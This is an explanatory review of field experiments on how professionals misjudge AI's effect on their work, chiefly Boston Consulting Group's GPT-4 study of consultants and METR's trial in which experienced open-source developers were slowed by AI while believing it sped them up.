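# Field experiments showing professionals misjudge where AI assistance helps or hurts their work

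## What it means to misjudge where AI helps

In a 2023 experiment, Boston Consulting Group consultants with access to GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, did better than colleagues without it on product-development tasks but worse on a business case that the researchers had designed to be hard for the model. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

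Both studies are field experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people or tasks to different conditions, and professionals did real or realistic work. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), working at the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), studied programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The participants were good at their jobs and on familiar ground, but they had trouble judging how AI would affect their work.

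### Reading the measurements

If a firm compares employees who use AI with those who don't, it may mistake other differences for the effect of the tool. The users might be younger or keener, or might use AI only for easy tasks. This distortion is called a selection effect. Random assignment guards against it by letting chance decide which people or tasks get the tool.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned each consultant to one of three groups: one with GPT-4, one with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it, and a control group that did the same work without AI. The control group shows how the others would probably have done without AI. Becker and colleagues assigned tasks to conditions instead of people. The programmers listed tasks that their projects needed, and a simulated coin flip made each one either AI-allowed, in which the programmer could use any AI tool or none, or AI-disallowed,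 which ruled out generative AI. The AI-disallowed tasks served as the control, although the same people worked under both conditions.

On the hard business case, about 84.5% of the control group reached the right recommendation, compared with 60% and 70.6% of the two groups with GPT-4. The GPT-4 groups' success rates were on average 19 percentage points lower, or about 23% lower relative to the control group's rate. The phrase "19% less likely" in the paper's abstract refers loosely to the 19-point difference.

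Any such figure also depends on who took part, and a different few hundred consultants would have produced a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. For consultants who had GPT-4 without the instruction, the estimated drop in correct answers is 13.9 percentage points, and the standard error in the paper implies an interval of roughly 4 to 24. This is good evidence that GPT-4 harmed their performance, but the size of the harm is quite uncertain.

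Becker and colleagues calculate the change in completion time by dividing the average time with AI allowed by the average time with AI disallowed, then subtracting one. A positive result means work was slower with AI allowed, and a negative result means it was faster.

### Forecast, recalled estimate and measured effect

Before the coin flip, the programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to cut their times by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut them by 20%, but it had actually increased them by 19%. The gap between belief and result shrank only from 43 percentage points to 39, even after hours of practice with the tools.

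Nobody does the same task fresh both with AI and without it, so professionals who estimate afterward how much AI helped or hurt have seen only one side of the comparison and have to imagine the other. This is why random assignment matters even when the participants are experts who have just finished the job.

The consulting experiment offers less direct evidence about belief. Dell’Acqua and colleagues infer from the consultants' performance with GPT-4 that they relied on it too much, rather than comparing the consultants' forecasts with a measured effect. The data clearly show that people with AI went wrong on the business case, but it is less clear what those people thought AI was doing for them.

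### Bias and discrimination

A person can misjudge AI in two ways that call for different remedies. One is bias, a consistent error about AI's average effect, such as expecting a saving when there is a loss. The other is poor discrimination, which means failing to tell the tasks where AI helps from those where it does not, however accurate the person is about the average.

In a hypothetical example, two workers estimate how AI affects four tasks that each take 100 minutes without it. Ruth overestimates AI's benefit by 25 percentage points on every task. Tom correctly estimates that the average effect is zero, but he confuses the tasks where AI helps with those where it hurts.

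| Task | True change in time with AI | Ruth expects | Tom expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30% | −55% | +30% |
| B | −10% | −35% | +10% |
| C | +10% | −15% | −10% |
| D | +30% | +5% | −30% |

Ruth has a large bias, but her discrimination is perfect because she ranks the four tasks correctly. If each worker uses AI wherever they expect it to save time, Ruth uses it on A, B and C and finishes in 370 minutes. She would have taken 360 minutes with perfect judgement and 400 without AI. Tom uses it on C and D and takes 440 minutes. Ruth can easily correct her error by subtracting 25 points from every expectation, but no single correction helps Tom.

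Bias can still do damage. If all four tasks had been like C, Ruth would have used AI on all of them and lost a tenth of her time.

People who build medical risk models make much the same distinction. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* defines discrimination as the ability to order patients correctly by outcome. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed outcomes. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. *Calibration*, a paper on predictive algorithms, gives the example of a model that discriminates well but overestimates every patient's risk.

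*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow AI from whether they follow it on the right occasions. It looks at decisions where the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own and the person can follow either. Three scores are calculated from the data: the best expected score anyone could get with the available information, the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person did, and the score the person achieved. The difference between the first and second scores is the loss from relying on AI too much or too little. The difference between the second and third, called discrimination loss, comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

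By this accounting, Ruth lost all ten minutes by using AI too often, since the three tasks she picked were the best three to pick. Tom used AI on two tasks, which is the right number, but lost 80 minutes by choosing the wrong two. On the same day, he showed both overreliance (using AI where it makes the result worse) and underuse (not using it where it would make the result better). Guo and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, people paired with an AI often score below the AI alone, as though they trusted it too little, yet most of their lost points come from accepting its wrong answers, as though they trusted it too much. Poor discrimination helps explain this puzzle because it can produce both results.

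The programmers' averages show a large bias, but they are much weaker evidence about discrimination, the ability to tell which jobs AI would shorten. Becker and colleagues found that forecast and actual times rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none). So the programmers had a fair idea of which jobs were long and which were short, but they could have had that without knowing where AI would help.

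### The jagged frontier

AI's strengths don't follow human ideas of difficulty, so a worker can't reliably tell where it will help by handing over the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the term "jagged frontier" for this mismatch. Among tasks that a professional would call equally hard, some lie inside the frontier, where a given model's help improves a worker's results, and others lie outside it, where the same model's help makes them worse. Coming up with ideas sounds difficult for a machine but turned out to be easy for language models, while some models struggled with basic arithmetic. One assignment can contain tasks from both sides of the frontier.

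Dell’Acqua and colleagues give three reasons why workers cannot see the frontier in advance. First, language models have capabilities that nobody deliberately built into them, and these grow fast, so experience with an older model is a doubtful guide to a newer one. Second, the models are useful across a very wide range of expert work. The authors say little about how this hides the frontier, but presumably a worker who has just used a model successfully for five kinds of task has little reason to suspect it will fail at a sixth. Third, the models produce wrong answers that look plausible. This is probably the most serious obstacle, because workers cannot learn from failures they do not notice. The authors add that the companies that made the models offered no guidance on how best to use them, so users had to rely on trial and error and tips in online forums.

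The frontier in this sense concerns what happens to a person's results, not how the model scores on its own. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use "jaggedness" for the model's own profile, measured against human performance. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and one below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the average on both. The team acknowledges that two tests can only illustrate the method, but the results show how quickly a weak spot can disappear. The team also proposes comparing the jaggedness that appears on benchmarks (standardised tests of models) with the jaggedness that users perceive. The two may differ because users cannot get the tested performance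 out of the model, or because the tests do not resemble their work.

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting study, still calls the jagged frontier a key feature of AI in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. He says hard mathematics was outside the frontier until recently. Workers who have learned which tasks AI can help with therefore have to keep updating that knowledge.

### Why an optional tool should do no harm

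The programming trial measured a 19% slowdown on tasks where AI was allowed. This was surprising because the instructions let programmers use AI as much or as little as they found helpful. Becker and colleagues point out that one might expect allowing AI to leave completion time unchanged at worst, since someone who wants to work fast will put away a tool they see slowing them down. More generally, an optional tool should not harm a person who judges it correctly, because that person uses it where it helps and works as before where it hurts.

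Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, builds the same reasoning into an economic model. A user who can see how reliable the AI is on each task relies on it only where it helps. That user never does worse than without it, and gets some value even from a model too unreliable to use for everything. A user who knows only the model's average quality has to use it for everything or not at all. On this view, jaggedness is an information problem that hurts people who cannot tell how reliable the AI is on their task.

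Misjudging where AI helps matters a good deal under self-directed delegation, where workers, rather than a rule or a manager, decide which tasks or parts of tasks to give to AI. This arrangement is appealing because workers know their tasks best, but they can expect to benefit only if they also know how AI will affect those tasks, which is a separate kind of knowledge.

The principle also assumes that the worker wants what the researcher measures. Some programmers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, and a person may sensibly choose to work more slowly if the work is easier. The researchers could not establish whether this contributed to the slowdown.

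Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, use a mathematical model to show that AI advice can lower the quality of decisions even when nobody makes a mistake. In their example, a decision maker must choose whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 units if the patient is a severe case (a 10% chance), 1 if the patient is a low-risk case (30%), and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%). Without AI, the decision maker runs some tests first. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 units on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the testing leaves 0.120.

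Now an AI system identifies every severe case perfectly. The decision maker treats those patients, decides that testing the rest is no longer worth the effort, and leaves them all untreated, including the low-risk patients who would have gained a little from treatment. The value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300 units. Because the decision maker no longer has to do any testing, they count this as a large improvement, even though patients are worse off on average.

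Chen and colleagues prove that advice cannot lower decision quality in this way when there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, but it can when there are three. Even the decision maker's private gain depends on how the model accounts for the effort of gathering information. Under a different formula for that effort, they find a case in which advice lowers both the quality of the decision and its net value. The advice in their model arrives whether or not anyone asks for it, so the result does not quite refute the principle for a tool that workers can choose not to use. But it does mean that worse work with AI does not prove bad judgement. This problem mostly does not apply to the programming trial, because the programmers stated their beliefs about completion time, which the researchers measured, and on average had the direction of the effect wrong.

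The two main studies prioritized different outcomes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mainly measured quality, using graders' scores on the product-development tasks and whether consultants made the right recommendation on the business case. They also recorded time. On the business case, consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner but were wrong more often, so measuring time alone would have made GPT-4 appear helpful. Becker and colleagues mainly measured time. The programmers' work went through each project's usual, demanding review, and the total included time spent on corrections after review.

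## The consulting-firm experiment with GPT-4

In mid-2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) each set aside about five hours for made-up client work so that researchers could measure how GPT-4 affected the results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues released their findings as a working paper that September. *Organization Science* published a revised version in March 2026 with nearly the same numbers, apart from a smaller gain in the quality of the product-development work.

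BCG's senior staff helped design the tasks, the firm collected the data, and three of the nine authors worked there. A fourth author, who helped lead the analysis, advised the firm on AI strategy.

### Who took part and what they did

The participants were volunteers and made up about 7% of the BCG consultants who do client work without managing others. Roughly half had been at the firm for a year or less. People who volunteer for an experiment on AI may be keener on it than their colleagues, so the results could be a poor guide to more reluctant professionals. The authors also warn that experienced managers might respond differently.

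The researchers randomly gave 385 consultants a set of product-development tasks and the other 373 a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which measured their existing skill at that kind of work. For the main task, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a half-hour overview of how to prompt it. Both AI groups used a chat tool that BCG had built on the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023.

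The consultants had reason to try hard. They earned a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus if they made an honest effort, though the bottom 5% of performers lost that recognition. Supervisors learned who was in the top 20%. Working faster earned the consultants nothing, because BCG's appraisals ignore how long work takes if it arrives on time.

The averages for each group were as follows.

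| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product tasks** | | | |
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Business case** | | | |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the advice (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

### Eighteen questions about a shoe

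Consultants with the product tasks had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about launching a new shoe. They had to think of at least ten ideas for a neglected market or sport, pick the best, describe a prototype, divide the market into segments, write slogans, plan a focus group and draft a press release. For the last question, they had to outline a 2,500-word magazine article. The researchers designed these tasks to be inside the frontier, and had checked that GPT-4 could produce useful answers from simple prompts.

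Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more questions and reached the last one 25.1% sooner. Graders who did not know who had used AI also rated their answers higher. The test statistics in the paper imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would outscore a randomly chosen one without it about 93% of the time, or 98% if the GPT-4 user had also received the overview.

The size of the quality gain is less certain. The working paper put it at just over 40%, and the published version puts it at about 32%. Neither version explains the change, but the completion and timing results are identical in both, so the difference evidently comes from the human grading. Two graders scored each answer in the working paper, and three did in the published version. Under the newer grades, the control group's average rose from 4.10 to 4.38, and the AI users' lead over it fell from 1.65 points to 1.39.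 The smaller lead accounts for most of the drop in the percentage gain.

Other graders' scores produced different percentages. When GPT-4 itself scored the answers, the gain was 17% to 19%, partly because it graded the control group more leniently. Three design students with experience in footwear graded all 18 questions, and their marks imply a gain of 36% to 39%. When design students judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%.

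Every grader's scores showed an improvement with GPT-4. The published figure of 32% doesn't mean much, because a scale from 1 to 10 has no natural zero. On a scale from 0 to 9, the same judgements would have given 41%. It is safer to say that GPT-4 added about 1.4 points out of ten, roughly three times the standard deviation of the control group's scores.

Weaker consultants seemed to gain the most. In the working paper, AI users who had scored in the bottom half on the first task, inventing a drink, did 43% better on the shoe task, while those in the top half did 17% better. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, where several of the authors work, gives 31% and 11% for the published version.

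The working paper's figures compare AI users with their own earlier scores rather than with the control group, which exaggerates the difference between weaker and stronger consultants' gains. Scores depend partly on luck, so people who score very low or very high on one task tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing else changes. In the published analysis, an extra point on the drink task predicted only about 0.17 of an extra point on the shoe task, which suggests that luck, or something else specific to the task, mattered a good deal. Weaker consultants may well have gained more from GPT-4, but comparing weak and strong members of the control group in the same way would better show how much more.

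*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own report on the experiment, also found that the ideas of consultants with GPT-4 were 41% less diverse than those of the control group. The researchers measured this by using software to represent the meaning of each idea as a list of numbers, then comparing ideas from different people. A consultant reading only her own ten ideas could not have known that her colleagues had written very similar ones.

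### The brand case

The consultants with the business case advised the head of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with three brands: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. They had an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words saying which brand he should invest in to increase revenue, why, and what he should do with that brand. They had a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders.

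The spreadsheet looked complete but was misleading on its own. The interview notes contained details that changed what the figures meant, and a consultant who combined the two would choose a different brand. To take an invented example, the figures might show one brand growing fastest, while a manager mentions in passing that most of the growth came from a single order that will not be repeated.

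The researchers started with the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews and adapted it until GPT-4 got it wrong when given the case's instructions, data and interviews. Candelon and colleagues say that participants could still solve it by using their own judgement or prompting GPT-4 to work through the problem more carefully.

GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points, or by 24.5 points for consultants who had also received the overview. Candelon and colleagues report that even the consultants who had done best on the first task did 17% worse with GPT-4.

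About 15% of consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, compared with 35% of those with it. So on net, GPT-4 accounts for a little over half of the AI users' mistakes, and the rest would probably have happened anyway.

About 65% of the AI users got the case right. GPT-4's first answer was supposed to be wrong, so most of these consultants must have overruled it, pressed it for a better one or worked out the answer themselves. Among consultants who had been warned about wrong answers, 60% reached the right recommendation, so Candelon and colleagues go too far when they write that even these participants "did not challenge its output".

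Time pressure doesn't explain the errors either. The consultants had an hour, and even the control group used only 38 minutes on average. Consultants with GPT-4 spent 18% less time than the control group, and those with the overview spent 30% less.

### Wrong advice that read well

The researchers also had each note graded from 1 to 10 for how clear, persuasive and coherent its reasoning was. The graders were business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part, and the researchers did not tell them which brand was right. These graders gave notes written with GPT-4 scores 18% higher than the control group's, or 25% higher if the writer had also had the overview.

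The paper's estimates imply that notes written with GPT-4 scored around 7 even when their advice was wrong, while notes written without it that gave the right advice averaged just under 6. A manager choosing between the two by how well they were argued would have tended to favour the wrong ones.

Part of this gap may come from differences between the people who wrote the wrong notes in each group. Only about 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand, compared with about 85 in the AI groups, and many of those 85 would have been right on their own. Those people may have been better consultants and writers than the 20. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned, and that comparison shows that GPT-4 made the advice more persuasive but less accurate.

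The two effects came from different parts of the same assignment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the persuasive writing in the brand case was inside the frontier, although the analysis was not. A consultant could therefore have done the analysis alone and asked GPT-4 to help write up the answer, and the working paper describes one who did this.

### Did the prompting overview do harm?

The overview was meant to help people use GPT-4 well. According to Candelon and colleagues, it lasted about 30 minutes. Participants learned some good practices, saw them applied to an example and then practised with GPT-4 on the task they had just finished without it. Participants assigned the brand case also saw an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly, and the instructors warned them not to rely on the model heavily for this kind of problem.

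The consultants given both GPT-4 and the overview nevertheless did worst, with a success rate 10.6 percentage points below that of consultants given GPT-4 without the overview. Candelon and colleagues call this "considerably worse" and find it puzzling, but add that it doesn't mean all training is ineffective.

The evidence that the overview itself lowered accuracy is fairly weak. If it had made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance in about 8% to 10% of experiments, above the conventional 5% threshold. The group sizes imply a 95% confidence interval from about 23 percentage points worse to 1 point better. The gap would have closed if 13 more of the 125 people with the overview had answered correctly.

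The evidence that the overview made people faster is much stronger. After adjusting for how quickly each consultant had worked on the first case, Dell'Acqua and colleagues find that consultants with GPT-4 alone took about 12% less time than the control group, while those who also had the overview took about 30% less. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The product tasks may help to explain the result. The overview raised the quality of answers about the shoe by a further 0.2 points or so. On the brand case, consultants with the overview wrote more coherent notes but got fewer right answers. The overview seems to have strengthened the effects GPT-4 already had, as one would expect if it led people to rely on GPT-4 more without making them any better at knowing when to. If it had taught them to tell good answers from bad, it should also have reduced the harm on the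 brand case.

In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each consultant's answers on the product tasks with the text GPT-4 had produced for them, and found that consultants given the training overview kept more of GPT-4's text. The training may have taught them to get better drafts, which they then had less reason to change, or it may have made them more willing to give up their own judgement. The researchers could not tell which. They made this comparison only on the product tasks, where copying was associated with higher scores, so it doesn't show that consultants with the overview copied more on the brand case.

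The practice session could also have led consultants to trust GPT-4 too much. They tried it on the first case, which was about which of Kleding's sales channels the company should focus on. If GPT-4 handled that case well, seeing it succeed firsthand may have impressed them more than a warning about its failures.

### Why did they accept the wrong answer?

The authors and BCG have proposed several reasons why capable people made mistakes with GPT-4, including misplaced trust. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training overview made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Their guess fits the results, but the only results they cite for it are the consultants' scores, which don't measure confidence.

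Another possibility is that GPT-4 was persuasive. In conversations afterwards, many participants told the researchers that its reasons had sounded very convincing. Candelon and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produced those reasons after making its recommendation, so they were not the basis for it. A consultant who judged the answer by the quality of the argument would have been misled. The graders' scores make this explanation more plausible, since people who did not know the answer also found the notes written with GPT-4's help more convincing. But the conversations were informal, and people who have just made a mistake have a reason to say that the argument for it was good.

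The consultants may also have put in less effort. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" for people who stop paying attention because the machine seems to be doing well. The shorter working times fit this explanation, but they also fit the other two, because someone who trusts an answer or finds it convincing has no reason to keep working on it.

Consultants on the brand case could stop as soon as they finished, whereas those on the product tasks had to stay for the full 90 minutes. BCG did not reward speed, but a busy consultant on the brand case could save time by accepting a plausible answer. Some errors might therefore reflect a choice to save effort rather than a mistaken belief about GPT-4.

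The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations, since the researchers varied only who had GPT-4 and who had the overview. They could have tested the role of persuasion by giving some consultants GPT-4's recommendation without its reasons, and the role of effort by making everyone stay for the full hour. In its summary, the Digital Data Design Institute attributes the failure to over-reliance, "not ignorance of the task". The control group's success does show that most of these consultants could have solved the case, but "over-reliance" describes what the consultants did without explaining why.

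### What the consultants believed about GPT-4

The researchers do not report asking anyone to predict how much GPT-4 would help, so the claim that the consultants misjudged it is an inference from their behaviour. The analysis does use seven questions about AI from a survey that the consultants took before the tasks. These covered how much of their work AI already did, whether it could automate their jobs, how often they used ChatGPT, and how familiar they were with text generators, image generators, prompting and how language models work.

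The inference is reasonable up to a point for the brand case. Nobody had to use GPT-4's answer, and anyone who recognised it was wrong could have ignored it and done about as well as the control group. The drop in right answers therefore suggests that some people accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4.

The result doesn't show that the consultants expected GPT-4 to be good at the case. A consultant with serious doubts might still have asked it for an answer, planning to check it, and then checked it badly. The paper also describes AI use in the experiment as strongly encouraged. The consultants had signed up for a study of AI, and their employer had given them a special tool for it, so it's not surprising that 97.6% of them used it at least once. The result is evidence about how well professionals evaluate an AI system's answers, but much weaker evidence about how well they delegate when they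 also decide whether to ask.

It also can't show how well anyone tells suitable tasks from unsuitable ones. Candelon and colleagues describe a paradox in which people mistrust AI where it is most valuable and trust it too much where it is incompetent. Their evidence for the mistrust is that consultants who changed GPT-4's product drafts more tended to score lower. But the amount of editing wasn't randomly assigned, so the heavy editors may have differed in other ways or started with worse drafts. Their evidence for the excessive trust comes from the brand case, which a different group of consultants did, so no consultant could have made both mistakes.

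### One case, chosen to fool one model

The researchers picked the brand case because GPT-4 failed at it. This was a good way to study what happens when a model is wrong and its users don't know it, but it doesn't measure how often consultants meet such cases. A firm should be much more worried if they make up one assignment in five than if they make up one in five hundred, and the results don't show which is closer to the rate at BCG. The gains on the shoe tasks have the same limitation, because the researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 was good at them.

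Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that GPT-4 was so capable that they had difficulty designing a task on which skilled consultants would consistently beat it. But they also wanted the task to have one clearly right answer that most consultants could find within an hour. Work that doesn't meet both conditions might still go wrong with GPT-4, and the mistakes would be harder to notice.

The evidence of harm also comes from a single case. With 373 participants, the experiment gives a fairly good estimate of how GPT-4 affected answers about Kleding, but more participants would not have shown whether the drop on another difficult case would be 5 points or 40. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one task outside the frontier is a limitation.

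A jagged frontier also requires that the tasks on either side look equally hard to a professional. The researchers designed the shoe and the brand case to be of comparable complexity, and 11 senior BCG executives confirmed that the skills involved matter for the job, which is different from rating the two tasks equally difficult. The researchers registered the groups, outcomes and main analyses before the experiment, so they did not find the effects by searching through the data, but the idea of the frontier was not in that plan and is an interpretation they added.

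BCG ran another experiment the following year, which Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, call its second major field experiment on how people should work with generative AI. Generalist consultants tried data-science tasks that AI could not fully automate, with 90 minutes for each. BCG's *Pushing GenAIs Limits to Expand Capabilities* (2024) lists the tasks: writing code to clean data, building a tool to predict sports results for betting, and judging whether ChatGPT's statistical results made sense. On the coding task, consultants with AI reached 86% of the standard set by BCG's data scientists, an improvement of 49 points. This shows that AI can help people with work outside their expertise, whereas the brand case concerned work they could already do well without it.

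No one seems to have published a rerun of the brand case with a newer model. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may well find what it missed in the interview notes. Ethan Mollick writes in *Sign of the future*, a One Useful Thing post about OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5, that the frontier is still jagged. If so, professionals still face cases of this kind, though probably not this one. To test whether they have become better at catching newer models' mistakes, researchers would first have to find a new case that those models get wrong.

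## METR's first trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues asked their participants directly about AI's effect on their work, before and after they did it, and could compare the answers with the measured effect. The BCG researchers had to infer consultants' views of GPT-4 from how they used it.

### The developers and their to-do lists

The 16 developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The researchers found them through their own contacts, online forums and public profiles on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the 51 people who filled in a form, the researchers kept those with a long record on their project and enough free time. On average, the developers had spent five years on their projects and contributed about 1,500 changes. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning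 library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

The developers listed tasks such as fixing bugs and adding features, and broke bigger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. In their forecasts for working with AI, they assumed they would use the tools as well as they could. After the coin flips, they completed 136 AI-allowed tasks and 110 AI-disallowed ones, in whatever order they liked.

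For the AI-allowed tasks, most of the developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. They usually used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were close to the best models available at the time. Developers received basic training in Cursor during a half-hour introductory call, and the researchers sometimes sent tips later when they noticed someone missing an easy improvement.

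After each task, developers reported how long they had actively worked on it, including any changes a reviewer asked for but not time spent waiting for the review. They earned $150 an hour, with no bonus for speed, because Becker and colleagues feared that a bonus would tempt them to split up tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay gave developers little reason to hurry, but it applied equally whether or not AI was allowed.

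### From 34% to 19%

Developers' reported times were on average 34% longer for tasks where AI was allowed than for tasks where it was not. This comparison overstates the slowdown because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group, and those would have taken longer anyway. Becker and colleagues therefore report a 19% increase instead. Developers had forecast that the AI-allowed tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Chance alone would produce a difference of this size more than a quarter of the time.

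To correct for this, the researchers fitted an equation to all 246 tasks:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, used as a measure of difficulty. ε covers everything else that affected the time, such as a bug that was harder to fix than it looked. A computer finds the values of α, β and δ that bring the equation closest to the actual times. β measures how times differed between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast. It was about 0.174, and since e^0.174 is 1.19, tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed.

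The logarithms make the comparison proportional. Spending 30 minutes on a 20-minute job counts as much as spending three hours on a two-hour job, so a handful of very long tasks cannot dominate the result. This proportional comparison probably explains part of the drop from 34% to 19%. If times rise in proportion to forecasts, correcting for difficulty alone would only lower the figure to about 22%.

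Becker and colleagues state in an appendix that converting β into a change in average time also assumes that AI did not make completion times more variable. If AI made a few tasks take far longer while barely affecting the rest, the true rise in average time could be above 19%.

The equation uses only the developers' forecasts for working without AI, so their large errors about AI's effect don't affect it. They made these forecasts before the coin flip, so the outcome could not have influenced them. The researchers also calculated the effect in four other ways, including the simple 34% comparison, and found a slowdown each time.

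### What developers and experts expected

Across all the tasks, the developers forecast an average of about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it, a saving of 24%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average beliefs and the measured effect correspond to the following times.

| | Minutes with AI | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 | −24% |
| Developers' recalled estimate | 80 | −20% |
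| Economists' forecast | 61 | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | −38% |
| Measured effect | 119 | +19% |

A developer with average beliefs and average results would have expected AI to save 24 minutes on this task, lost 19 minutes, and afterwards believed that AI had saved 20.

People often underestimate how long their work will take, but these developers forecast their unaided work fairly accurately. The tasks took about two hours on average, and the raw difference between the conditions was 34%, so AI-disallowed tasks must have averaged roughly 100 minutes and AI-allowed ones roughly 135. The developers had forecast 106 minutes for the first group, slightly too long, and 87 for the second, far too short. Almost all of their average error came from misjudging how AI would affect the time.

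Developers forecast their times assuming they would use AI, but the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it. The difference should be small, because developers used AI on about 84% of a sample of 44 recorded AI-allowed tasks. Working without AI on some tasks might shrink an expected saving somewhat, but it can't turn the saving into a loss.

The experts' predictions were even further off than the developers'. While the trial was still running, Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result from a description of the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. The experts could earn up to $50, or $100 in about a third of cases, with the payment falling as the square of their error. Someone who predicted a 39% saving would have earned about $18 of the $50. Knowing the code seems to have made the developers less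 optimistic than the experts, but they still expected AI to save time when it actually slowed them down.

### A single figure from memory

The recalled estimate is much cruder than the forecasts. It comes from a single question in the exit survey, reproduced in the paper, that covers all of a developer's tasks. Developers entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 1 if it had made no difference and 0.5 if it had made them half as fast. The researchers converted the answers to changes in time and averaged them, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks. Newman (2025), who had early access to the study, instead writes in *Not So Fast* that developers estimated AI's savings after each AI-allowed task.

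Some developers may have been relying on old memories, since the exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after their last task. They had a record of their own times, but each developer completed only about eight tasks with AI allowed and seven with it prohibited. Because the tasks also varied in difficulty, an individual would have struggled to spot a 19% slowdown even when looking for it.

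The 20% figure is good evidence that the developers, as a group, still had the direction of the effect wrong after using AI for hours. It doesn't measure whether they could tell afterwards which tasks AI had helped with. A developer might have accurately remembered a task that went badly with Cursor and still have been wrong about the average.

### Could they tell where AI would help?

The correlations between forecast and actual times don't answer this question, which requires comparing the time savings developers forecast with those they got.

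In an appendix, Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by how much time developers had forecast AI would save, and estimated AI's effect in each. Where developers had forecast a saving of a third or more, AI did not slow them down. The slowdown was larger in the middle group and largest where developers had expected the least from AI. They conclude that the forecasts were well calibrated in a relative sense, although they were wrong about the average.

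This pattern resembles the earlier example of Ruth, who was too optimistic about every task but ranked them correctly. If it is real, a simple rule such as "expect about 40 percentage points less than you think" might have corrected much of the error. Following that rule would also have meant not using AI on most tasks, since even the group with the highest expectations saved little time.

The evidence is too weak to settle the matter. Each task was done either with AI allowed or without it, never both, so the analysis can't measure the saving on any single task and can only compare group averages. Each group has about 80 tasks, split between the two conditions. The interval around the overall result is 37 percentage points wide, and for a group with a third of the data it would be roughly 65. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

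The same pattern could also appear across the whole group if developers who get more out of AI expect more from it on every task, even if none of them can tell which tasks it will help with most. The researchers looked at differences within each developer's own list as well as between developers, but this leaves even less data for each comparison. The trial weakly suggests that developers had some ability to tell where AI would help more, and gives much stronger evidence that their estimates were biased.

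### Is 16 developers enough?

METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial slowdown to a severe one. If AI had no effect, about 3% of such trials would produce a result at least this far from zero, which is not far below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The confidence interval also depends on whether the 16 developers are treated as the only people of interest or as a sample of developers in general. The five busiest completed 112 of the 246 tasks, so if they happened to be unusually bad at working with AI, they would skew the average. An interval meant to apply to developers in general should therefore account for chance in who took part as well as in how tasks were assigned.

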